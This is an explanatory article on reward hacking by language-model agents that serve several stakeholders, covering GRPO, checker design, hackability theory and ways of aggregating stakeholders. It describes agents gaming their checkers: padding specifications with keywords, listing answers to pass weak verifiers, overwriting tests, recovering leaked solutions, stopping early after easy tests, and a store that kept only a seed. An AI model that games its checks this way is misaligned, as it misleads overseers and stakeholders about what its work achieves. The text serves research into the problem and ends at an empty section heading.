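# Reward hacking in language-model agents that serve several stakeholders

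## What a checker measures and what stakeholders want

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system raises its training score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. It can occur in language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to hold conversations, call tools and produce documents over many steps. Developers now train these agents to bargain on someone's behalf or to find out what people need from a piece of software. The stakeholders are the people whose needs the work should serve. They are rarely present during training, so a language model or another program plays them, and an automatic procedure, the checker, grades what the agent produces.

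Suppose a hospital wants software for assigning beds. An agent interviews the ward nurses, the billing office and the IT security team, then writes a specification for programmers to build from. A program scores the result between 0 and 1. It gives 0.2 if all the required headings are present, 0.2 if the agent asked each department at least five questions, and 0.1 for each requirement whose keywords appear in the text, from a list of six that the agent cannot see. The nurses want to move patients immediately, but billing wants to approve every transfer first. The program's designers wrote the list before any interviews took place, and it has no entry for how to resolve this conflict.

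The case is invented, but real systems have similar parts. *Agent4RE* (2026) combines an interviewer agent, a stakeholder agent, an agent that cleans up the collected needs and another that writes a specification in a standard engineering format. The interviewer in *iReDev* (2025) questions more than one kind of stakeholder, such as the end user and the person who will deploy the system. Both projects steer their agents with written instructions. Centific's *BA Agent RL Environment* is designed for training. Its agents work through a four-stage requirements process on real enterprise work items, and they receive a reward at each step and a final score for the user stories (short statements of what a user needs) that they write.

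### How training works

Reinforcement learning, the usual method, repeats a cycle in which the agent attempts a task several times, the checker gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), an agent learns to question one simulated user, whose true intent stays hidden from it. On each turn, the agent can reason privately, ask the user something, or end the attempt by giving a final answer. The number the attempt receives is a proxy reward because it stands in for the intended task, meaning the outcome that designers and stakeholders want, whether or not anything measures it.

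Many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Older methods train a second model, a critic, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops the critic and compares attempts at the same task with one another. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

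that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (how widely the rewards spread). A positive advantage means that the attempt scored above the group's average, and a negative one that it scored below, as *OR Else* (2026) puts it. The update raises the probability of the text in attempts with positive advantages and lowers it for the negative ones. A clipping rule limits how hard any single update can push.

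Suppose four attempts at the hospital task score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The first attempt padded its specification with every feature common in hospital software and so hit five of the six keywords. The second found out about the quarrel over transfers and got both departments to accept a rule for emergencies, but hit only two keywords. The update makes the padding more likely and does not reinforce the emergency rule. The formula is working correctly, since the rewards are its only input.

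In the simplest versions, every word of an attempt receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the padding in a winning attempt as much as a good question in the same attempt. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the four attempts score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the last one has an advantage of about 1.7, which is more than the winner had in the first example, even though it leads by only 0.01. That difference might come from a better interview, but it might equally come from a quirk in the keyword list.

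When all attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This can happen with an all-or-nothing reward, such as the one Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes for mathematics and code, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On long tasks, every attempt may fail early in training, so designers add partial reward, which is credit for one component or intermediate step of a task, such as valid format or a question asked. The small open project *clarify-rl*, which trains an agent to ask about missing requirements, gives a weight of 0.20 to questions that reveal critical fields, 0.15 to asking few questions and 0.15 to inventing no values, and sets the score to zero if the final plan is malformed. According to its write-up, an agent cannot overdo any one component without losing on another. That may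 well hold among the listed components, but it does not protect a need that none of them scores.

### Four kinds of checker

A program is the cheapest checker to run and the most consistent. *Ecom-RLVE*, a set of training environments for shopping assistants, computes its rewards by comparing what the agent did with a hidden record of the customer's true goal, with no human or model acting as judge. This suits outcomes that someone can specify exactly in advance, such as the right product in the basket. But a program can apply its test correctly and still pass bad answers if the test is too weak. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of toy trains and asked for a general rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, for example that eastbound trains carry a red car. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. The program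 accepted these lists because it checked only whether each train got the right label.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that are scored separately, with the scores then combined. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2025) represents stakeholders' preferences as weighted rubrics in ordinary language, partly so that stakeholders can read and audit what the agent will pursue. Unlike a keyword match, a rubric can include criteria that depend on meaning, such as whether "the specification states who may overrule a bed assignment". Anything missing from the rubric still has no effect on the score. The weights also affect how disputes between stakeholders are resolved. If the nurses' criteria carry three points and billing's carry one, whoever set the weights has already decided most of the dispute between them, possibly without noticing that they disagreed.

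A language-model judge, which grades another model's output, can read a whole transcript and credit a need that the agent phrased in an unexpected way. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a test for interviewing agents in which a judge decides, turn by turn, whether a hidden requirement has been revealed. On 33 real interview dialogues with 555 turns, the judge's verdicts matched those of experts with a respectable Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). But those were ordinary interviews. An agent trained for thousands of steps against a judge will tend to produce transcripts that the judge grades too generously, and an ordinary sample may contain very few of these.

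Finally, the simulated stakeholder can do the grading: the language model playing the nurse reads the specification and reports whether she is satisfied. Its approval can depend on how the interview went as well as on the document, and it can take into account private needs that a general-purpose judge doesn't know about. It cannot reflect needs that nobody wrote into the simulated nurse's instructions. A user simulator, meaning a model that plays the user in training or testing, also may not behave like a person. *MIMESIS* (2026) explicitly trains simulators on 13 behaviours of real users, including hiding their criteria, gradually changing their requirements and refusing to cooperate with clarifying questions, because imitating typical replies may not produce those behaviours. An obliging simulator is easier to satisfy than a busy nurse, and it can spoil training even when it only answers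 questions and does no grading. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that their agent tended to hack its reward when its one simulated user revealed the goal in reply to generic questions.

These kinds mix in practice. A language-model judge usually scores the lines of a rubric, and programs often add up the result.

### Reward hacking and drift

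Definitions of reward hacking in the literature differ mostly in emphasis. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that exploit the environment or the evaluation, so that scores increase while task performance does not. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes shortcuts that satisfy a task's formal requirements but violate its objective. For agents with stakeholders, reward hacking can be defined as raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not advance, or that harms, the intended task. This definition does not depend on the agent's intent, so the padded specification counts even if the model has no representation of a checker and padding merely happened to score well. Whether a given proxy allows reward hacking depends partly on formal mathematical conditions.

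Spotting reward hacking requires a held-out measure, which is a measure of the intended task that the agent never trains on. Drift is a gap between the proxy reward and the held-out measure that grows over training. Helff and colleagues show drift in logic puzzles about trains, where a model can pass a weak test by listing trains by name instead of finding a real rule, such as one about red cars. Their stricter test renames the trains and changes nothing else, so only a real rule still passes. They trained two copies of one base model, changing only the test that supplied the reward. With the weak test as the reward, the gap between the weak and strict scores opened midway through training and kept widening. With the strict test, it stayed near zero. Because the two runs differed in nothing else, the weak test must have caused the gap. The result establishes the mechanism, but it covers one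 family of puzzles with no stakeholders, so it is weak evidence about how often the same thing happens in interviews or negotiations.

Drift is evidence of hacking, but it can mislead. In the hospital case, the proxy might keep climbing long after the agent's interviews have stopped improving because the agent is still learning to get the headings right, which is a legitimate part of the job. Drift can also miss hacking, since an agent that pads its specification from the first day shows a large gap that never grows. Detecting drift also requires a held-out measure. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents question one simulated client, separately scores how well the agent can answer questions about the requirements after the conversation and how well the software it then builds does on acceptance tests. A team that trained an agent on the first score could hold out the second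 to check for drift.

### Failures that resemble reward hacking

Incompetence, unlike reward hacking, leaves the score low. The best of the seven models that Jin and colleagues tested drew out only 32% of the simulated stakeholder's hidden requirements, and all seven drew out almost none of the preferences about visual style. No one had trained the models against that evaluation, and they gained nothing by missing the requirements. The two are harder to separate when a model takes a shortcut because it can't solve the task. Of the 498 shortcuts that Helff and colleagues counted across models, 458 came from the harder half of the puzzles, which suggests that models resort to listing names when the real rule is difficult to find. But GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. If the shortcuts were only failures to understand, more reasoning should have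 reduced them.

Tampering with the checker is also reward hacking, but it differs from padding. A coding agent that overwrites the tests it must pass has tampered with its checker, and a file comparison will show the change. The hospital agent leaves its checker intact and submits a document that scores 0.9 under the checker's own rules. The *MiMo-V2.6* report describes an intermediate case in which agents repairing software altered no tests but recovered a leaked solution from files left over when the developers set up the environment. For interviewing and bargaining agents, cases where the checker is intact are probably the greater worry, because there may be no forbidden action for a monitor to catch.

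"Goal drift" has a separate meaning that involves no training. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal, then sent it news items and emails from the fund's stakeholders that argued for the opposite goal. Given a plain instruction to maximise profit and then pressed about emissions, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no departure from the goal) to 1 (the greatest possible departure). The models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. The models' weights never changed and no reward was at stake, but the long conversation weakened the instruction's effect. In the hospital, the equivalent would be an agent that starts out neutral and, after forty messages from billing, writes billing's specification.

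Reward seeking concerns how a model arrives at its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the term for a model that represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In the paper's example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentions a grader that prefers even ones, and the model answers 4. According to the paper, neither reward seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model can learn the narrow habit of marking hard tests as "skip" without reasoning about a grader. A model that constantly thinks about its grader can also do honest work, if it expects the grader to reward that.

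There is some disagreement about what counts as reward hacking. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that guess which tests an evaluator will run, write a few easy ones, pass them and stop. Fu doesn't call this reward hacking, since the agent exploits no loophole. Under the definition above, it would count whenever the thin work earned a higher score than its quality warranted, whether or not the agent did anything resembling cheating. Fu's account is one practitioner's observation without controlled measurements, but it is easy to imagine an agent in an interview doing just enough to pass.

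Hard bargaining is the behavior most likely to be mistaken for reward hacking. A party's reservation price is the worst price it can accept and still be no worse off than without a deal. If the buyer's reservation price is 100 and the seller's is 60, a deal creates a total gain, or surplus, of 40, which the price divides between them. At a price of 90, the seller gains 30 and the buyer 10. If the seller's reservation price were 110, there would be no surplus, and walking away would be the right result. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 two-party negotiations among five models, in which the best performer opened far above cost and then conceded. This brought it both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of completed deals.

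In this example, an agent that sells at 90 has done its job if the seller is its principal, the one party on whose behalf it acts, even though the price may look greedy. The same transcript would be a failure for an agent employed to mediate fairly between buyer and seller, but a checker that counted only signed deals would give it full marks. A selling agent that accepts 50 to collect a reward for closing has hacked the reward under any interpretation, because its principal is worse off than with no deal.

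### What several stakeholders add

Even a single user can have needs that the checker doesn't measure. With several stakeholders, these hidden needs also depend on one another. The nurses may not mention emergencies until they learn that billing wants to approve transfers. An agent that asks each department its five questions separately can therefore earn full credit for asking without ever hearing about emergencies.

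If billing and the nurses want conflicting things, and only billing's wishes are easy to express as keywords, an agent can raise its average reward by serving billing, and the increase will look like general improvement. Even a sensible check for contradictions can hide this. *Agent4RE* instructs its clean-up agent to look for conflicting values, remove duplicates and reconcile overlaps. A specification without contradictions may come from a compromise that both departments accepted or from an agent that deleted the nurses' requirements, and a checker that tests for consistency would give both the same score.

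The hospital also has no one who knows all the requirements and could confirm success. In *SWE-Clar*, the simulated client has the complete requirements, and a supervising agent reviews each of the client's replies before the coding agent reads it. At the hospital, each department knows its own part, and the emergency rule could not have been listed beforehand because it doesn't exist until someone negotiates it. Asking each department afterwards whether it is satisfied yields three answers, and combining them into one number again requires weights. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes a related gap: evaluations of agents that gather or refine requirements have left open how the results compare in coverage and agreement.

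As of October 2026, no known experiment has trained an agent to serve three or more stakeholders whose requirements conflict and measured reward hacking in that setting. Most of the training studies have two bargaining parties or one simulated user, and nobody has tested whether their results apply to the hospital.

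## Theory of how one score misrepresents several parties

No known experiment has measured reward hacking in an agent trained to serve three or more conflicting stakeholders, so our understanding of that case comes mainly from theory, some of it much older than language-model agents. Suppose the hospital's nurses, billing office and IT security team each have four needs, 12 in all. This time the checker adds 0.2 for a valid format, 0.3 for naming every department, and 0.5 times the share of departments that sign off on the specification.

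A careful agent finds 10 of the 12 needs and notes that billing's approval step conflicts with the nurses' wish to move patients immediately. Billing sees its demand described as a problem and refuses to sign, so the agent scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. A vaguer agent writes a document that lists three needs and contains nothing to object to. All three departments sign, and that agent scores 1.0.

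### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if they ever disagree about which of two policies is better. A policy is a full description of an agent's behaviour: for every situation, the probability of each action. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under each function. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

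$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Let J₁ be the hospital checker's score and J₂ the number of needs in the specification. Careful interviewing (π) scores 0.83 and records 10 needs, while vague writing (π′) scores 1.0 and records 3, so the pair satisfies both inequalities. One such pair is enough to make the checker hackable. An unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

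Leaving things out of a proxy is sometimes safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a higher-scoring set of rooms is never worth less to the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Roughly, an omission is safe only if the omitted items together matter no more than any single item in the proxy. A checker that lists six of twelve equally important needs fails this test, because the six it omits together matter six times as much as any one it lists.

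Even the safe version assumes that the robot chooses its rooms without randomness. If it can also act at random, the proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 under the proxy and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and also cleaning the attic half the time, earns only 0.5 under the proxy but has a true value of 1.5. The random case is the relevant one for language models because they usually choose their words by sampling.

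The paper's main theorem generalises this. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same amount, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every slight variation on it. Then any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable. The proof starts from the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

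$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where R(s,a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F is the average number of times the policy takes that action there, with later steps discounted. Because the sum is linear in F, each reward sorts the small changes one could make to a policy into improvements on one side of a flat boundary and deteriorations on the other. Two boundaries at different angles leave a wedge of changes that raise one reward and lower the other. There is no wedge only if the boundaries coincide and both rewards improve in the same direction, in which case they are equivalent.

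Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts (the F values above) do not all lie on a single line.

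The theorem's conditions only partly hold for a language-model agent. It assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A conversation of limited length meets both conditions if the whole transcript counts as the situation. The requirement for an open set of policies is harder to meet, because the agent would have to be able to adjust its behaviour independently in every possible situation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁵ possible five-token openings, and a model with a trillion parameters cannot vary its response to each one separately. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite policy sets without an open subset allow unhackable proxies and others do not. The theorem therefore does not strictly prove that every imperfect proxy for a given language model is hackable, but pairs like the one at the hospital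 are easy to find.

Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of hackability doesn't predict what training will produce. It is symmetric, so it counts excellent behaviour with a low proxy score even if training would never find it. Their example is a dishwashing agent that solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts reward hacking only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one.

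The choice of definition matters at the hospital. If the agent captured six needs before training and three afterwards, it hacked its reward under either definition. If it captured two before training and three afterwards, it did not hack its reward under the later definition, even though careful interviewing would have captured 10.

### Paying for part of the job

Economists studied a version of this problem in human employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay worried that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, because tests measure basic skills reasonably well but hardly measure curiosity.

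In the model, the teacher chooses an effort t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school gains B(t₁, t₂) but observes only t₁, with some noise. It pays a fixed amount plus a rate α₁ for each unit of measured performance, and the teacher raises t₁ until the cost of a little more equals α₁. If the efforts are substitutes, so that more of one makes the other costlier, a higher α₁ draws effort away from t₂. The best rate for the school and the teacher together is

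$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The subscripts on B and C mark marginal benefits and costs, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. The numerator is the value of extra basic teaching minus the value of the other teaching it displaces. If the displaced teaching is valuable enough, the best rate is zero or negative, however accurate the test. If the efforts are complements (C₁₂ is negative), the displacement term changes sign and raises the best rate.

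Holmstrom and Milgrom use a home-renovation contractor as an extreme case. Finishing on time can be measured, but courtesy and attention to detail cannot, and the job is worthless without them. The contractor must divide the same attention between punctuality and these unmeasured qualities. Any bonus for punctuality moves all of that attention to punctuality, so the best contract is a flat wage. This assumes the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus.

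*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the argument to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without crashing, but not for letting other drivers in. Parts of the 1991 model don't apply to a trained policy, which has no wage and no aversion to risk. The central result requires only that training respond to the score, which it does by design, and that the scored work compete with the unscored work for a limited resource. For example, if an interviewing agent may ask 20 questions and earns credit for asking each of three departments five, it has five left for following up a conflict. If one good question both earns credit and exposes the conflict, the two kinds of work are complements, and rewarding the scored work is beneficial.

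Giving every attempt the same score is like paying a flat wage, and the model keeps the habits it had before. If those habits are already decent, leaving a component out of the reward can be better than scoring it badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. At the hospital, one agent could format the specification and train on a format check, while the interviewer never trains on that check.

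Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, rebuild the model for trained agents. An agent divides a limited budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Its behaviour looks as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities, with weights

$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i \ \text{ if scored}, \qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\lambda)\,w_i \ \text{ if not}$$

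where wᵢ is what quality i is worth to the designer, rᵢ is the reward for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. Suppose keyword coverage (scored) and conflict resolution (unscored) are worth 1 each, the reward weight is also 1, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The ideal split of effort is half and half. At λ = 0.5 the agent spends 80% on keywords, and at λ = 0.9 it spends 99%. Total quality falls by about 5% and 23% respectively.

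Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation, which seems stronger than their model supports. The weights already discount unscored work, so the model assumes much of this conclusion. The model also assumes that the quality of each dimension depends only on the effort put into it, though Wang and Huang accept that correlations between dimensions would soften the effect. The paper proposes tests but reports no experiment.

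It also argues, correctly, that a single overall score can control only one direction in the space of qualities. One direction is enough if the score exactly matches the designer's objective, because that score would be safe to maximise. But when several departments want different things, they may not agree on any direction.

### Combining several parties into one number

Suppose for the moment that the checker knows exactly how much each department would gain from a specification, compared with having no new software. It still needs a rule for combining the three gains. Three common rules are to add them up, to take the gain of the worst-off department, and to multiply them. For three possible specifications, the rules give:

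| Specification | Nurses | Billing | IT security | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | **19** | 1 | 81 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | **5** | 125 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 4 | **192** |

Each rule picks a different winner. If the hospital's managers would on reflection endorse the product rule, but the checker computes the sum, the checker is a hackable proxy even though every entry in the table is correct.

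The rules also give different weight to the same improvement. Starting from A, an extra point for either the nurses or IT security raises the sum by the same amount. The nurses' point raises the product by 11%, while IT security's doubles it. Under the worst-off rule, the nurses' point doesn't change the score.

The sum and the worst-off rule depend on the departments using the same scale. If the model that plays IT security gave scores three times as high for the same specifications, C would win under both rules. The ranking by product would not change, because tripling one column triples every product. But the product requires an accurate no-deal level for each party. The product is zero whenever one party gains nothing, and if two parties lose out, multiplying their two negative numbers gives a positive one.

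An error in measuring the lowest score also changes the result of the worst-off rule by the full amount of the error, but changes an average of three scores by only a third of it. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal reward as a sum with fixed weights. It separates estimating each party's satisfaction from weighting it, because a language-model judge that does both at once can change its weights between readings.

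### What the voting theorems rule out

Arrow's theorem, from 1951, concerns rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can at once accept every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The theorem is sometimes taken to mean that no fair combination of preferences is possible, which is broader than what it proves.

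The rules in the table use more than rankings, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to them directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents the theorem as a consequence of allowing only ordinal information, meaning how each person ranks the options. The entry reports that Arrow thought comparisons of welfare between people had no meaning, while the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using them. A checker that adds the nurses' 9 to billing's 9 makes the kind of comparison Sen defended, and also treats the two nines as equal. The rankings cannot supply that assumption, so whoever designs the reward must make it, and training will not test it. The theorem also poses no obstacle when the departments happen to agree.

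A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Shah's lecture slides, *CSC304 L15*, present the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that with three or more options, no deterministic rule can at once be strategyproof, let every option win under some set of preferences, and avoid a dictator. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* describes a more general version that covers any deterministic collective decision, which would include decisions based on scores.

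When the scores are honest, the worst-off rule selects B, which gives the nurses 5. If the nurses claim that B is worth 0 to them, B's lowest score becomes 0, so the rule selects C, which has a lowest score of 4 and gives the nurses 8.

Here a stakeholder misreports, and the agent has done nothing wrong. In training, a simulated nurse who follows fixed instructions gains nothing by exaggerating, so the theorem has little bearing unless the models playing the stakeholders are also learning. It matters more once real departments notice that objecting loudly changes the specification. Neither theorem implies that an agent will hack its reward.

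### From scores to updates

The hospital's two documents differ by only 0.17 in score, but GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. As a result, the rarer the vague document is in a group, the more strongly the update reinforces it each time it appears. In a group with one careful and one vague attempt, the advantages are −1 and +1. With three careful attempts and one vague one, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.072, so the vague attempt gets +1.73 and each careful one gets −0.58. In a group of eight with a single vague attempt, the vague attempt gets +2.65.

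Both documents earn full marks for format and naming, so that half of the reward drops out of these figures when GRPO subtracts the group average. The update depends entirely on the sign-offs, the component that penalises exposing a conflict.

Scoring by the least satisfied stakeholder, so that the agent cannot ignore anyone, triples the vague document's lead over the careful one, from 0.17 to 0.5. Under this rule, the lowest sign-off replaces the share of sign-offs in the score, with a signature counted as 1 and a refusal as 0. The vague document still scores 1.0, but the careful one drops to 0.5 because billing refused.

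In a group made up only of these two kinds of document, the larger gap changes nothing, since GRPO rescales it away. It matters in mixed groups. Add two failed attempts that name every department but have an invalid format and no signatures, and so score 0.3 each:

| Attempt | Score, share of sign-offs | Advantage | Score, lowest sign-off | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.83 | +0.72 | 0.50 | −0.09 |
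| Vague | 1.00 | +1.25 | 1.00 | +1.66 |
| Failed (each of two) | 0.30 | −0.98 | 0.30 | −0.79 |

Training under the original rule reinforces careful interviewing, but less than it reinforces vagueness. Switching to the rule meant to protect the weakest party makes training mildly discourage careful interviewing.

The fault lies in the rule's input. Suppose the 10 needs in the careful agent's document are all four of the nurses', all four of IT security's and two of billing's, while the vague document has one from each department. The careful document scores higher on needs met whether the rule uses the sum, the worst-off department or the product, but the vague one scores higher on signatures under all three. Changing between these rules doesn't fix the problem, because signatures are still easier to get by leaving things out.

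A different distortion arises when the components of a reward vary by different amounts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analyse what happens when GRPO adds up several rewards before computing the advantage. For large groups, the correlation between one component Rᵢ and the advantage A is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where σᵢ is that component's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other components. If the components are unrelated, this reduces to σᵢ/σ. In one of the paper's simulations, two unrelated rewards had standard deviations of 1 and 5. The formula puts their correlations with the advantage at about 0.20 and 0.98, so the update almost ignores the steadier reward.

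At the hospital, billing might score every specification either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the nurses' scores stay within a narrow band, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio is again five to one. The reward weights both departments equally, but the nurses have almost no influence on the update. If the departments also disagree, with a correlation of −0.5 between their scores, the nurses' score has a correlation of about −0.33 with the advantage. Updates would then tend to make the nurses less satisfied, even though their satisfaction is a positive term in the reward. A bargaining reward has the same structure if it is the sum of a large bonus for closing a deal and a small share of the surplus.

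Ichihara and colleagues' experiments used several reward functions but did not involve stakeholders. They trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, more variable one for readability. GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three. In one example, a Llama model reached a readability score of 0.99 by replying in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini, used as a held-out judge, chose the trained Llama model's output over the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons, but it chose the GRPO-trained version in 66% and 53% of comparisons for the other two models. The translations therefore did not always get worse overall, even though the high-variance reward dominated in all three models.

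Their remedy is to standardise each component within the group before adding them up. In the conflicting hospital case, both departments' scores would then correlate at +0.5 with the advantage. This is another aggregation rule, and it has drawbacks. If billing's scores vary more because billing has more at stake, standardising discards that information. It can also magnify noise, so that if the nurses' scores differ only through noise in the judge, that noise counts as much as billing's real preferences. Standardising also doesn't help the careful agent in the 12-needs example when the group holds only careful and vague documents, because only the sign-offs vary there.

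### Whether better requirements would suffice

An obvious response is to write a better checker. If the hospital's reward included a term for the share of the 12 needs in the specification, a weight of about 0.29 on that term would be enough to put the careful document ahead. Under the least-satisfied rule, the weight would have to be 0.86.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that such repairs are worthwhile but can never be known to be complete. It describes software development as a loop in which an agent revises a program until an evaluator accepts it. The evaluator relies on written requirements and a model of the environment, which is a set of assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run. The requirements may differ from what stakeholders want (the requirement gap), and the model may differ from the world (the model gap).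 The paper says reward hacking happens when optimisation selects a program because it benefits from one of these gaps.

Krentsel and colleagues' main case is an optimiser that was supposed to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values and returns them on request. It reported about six times the throughput. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program kept only a seed and regenerated the values on demand. Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to write down the requirement that a store must keep whatever its clients give it. The benchmark was also unrealistic, since real clients do not supply predictable values, and fixing either problem would have left the other in place.

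The paper gives several arguments against complete requirements. People can often judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. They also discover what they want by seeing results. For example, a company may realise only after an agent has issued a large refund that refunds need human approval. Listing a verdict for every possible situation is infeasible, and a model trained to predict stakeholders' verdicts could match all the past ones and still be wrong about new cases. Requirements can also hide disagreements. In one of the paper's examples, the networking and billing teams interpret an instruction to prioritise VIP traffic differently.

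The objection holds in bounded cases. Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two small numbers, because its requirement fits on one line and a proof can cover every input. The train puzzles of Helff and colleagues are similar, since training on the stricter test nearly eliminated the problem. Krentsel and colleagues would not count those puzzles as reward hacking. The instructions called for a general rule, but the program checking the answers did not enforce them. They call this an evaluation gap and consider it closable in principle. The broader definition of reward hacking used here includes it.

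A hospital's needs are not bounded in this way. The argument about open systems establishes that nobody can certify a list of requirements as complete, but not how often an agent will find and exploit whatever is missing. The paper supports the claim that agents will do so with a table of incidents, from which a rate cannot be calculated.

Agents that gather requirements are hard to score in real use, because a complete list of requirements to score them against would make the interview unnecessary. In simulation, designers can write all 12 needs in advance, hide them in the simulated departments' instructions and reward the agent for finding them. The score then covers every need in the simulation, but the simulated departments are only a model of the real environment.

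*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that errors in a model of the environment can be exploited even when the reward is fixed. It compares two versions of how the environment responds and calls the pair exploitable if one policy beats another in the first version but loses to it in the second. On large sets of policies, exploitation is essentially unavoidable unless the two versions rank all policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee safety either, unlike in the corresponding result for rewards. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed guarantee holds, which suggests that short interviews may be safer to simulate than long ones.

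Suppose a simulated nurse answers "Is there anything else?" by listing all her needs, whereas a real nurse thinks of emergencies only when she hears about billing's approval step. An agent that asks each department only that generic question finds all 12 needs in simulation but perhaps seven with real staff. An agent that tells each department what the others demand uses more of its questions and finds 11 in either setting. Training in simulation would favour the generic question, even though the reward, the number of needs found, is exactly what the hospital wants. Deng and colleagues reported this kind of hacking with a single simulated user. With three departments, the simulation must also accurately reproduce how each one reacts to the others' demands.

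## Experiments on agents trained to bargain or share work

When two parties haggle over a price, a program can compute exactly what each gained using only their reservation prices and the agreed price. Nobody has to interpret a document or judge whether a department is satisfied. Experimenters can reward a model for some of these quantities and measure others without rewarding them, such as losing deals or the other side's gains. In each of the three training experiments below, all from 2026, language models played both the buyer and the seller.

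### Losing deals and walking away

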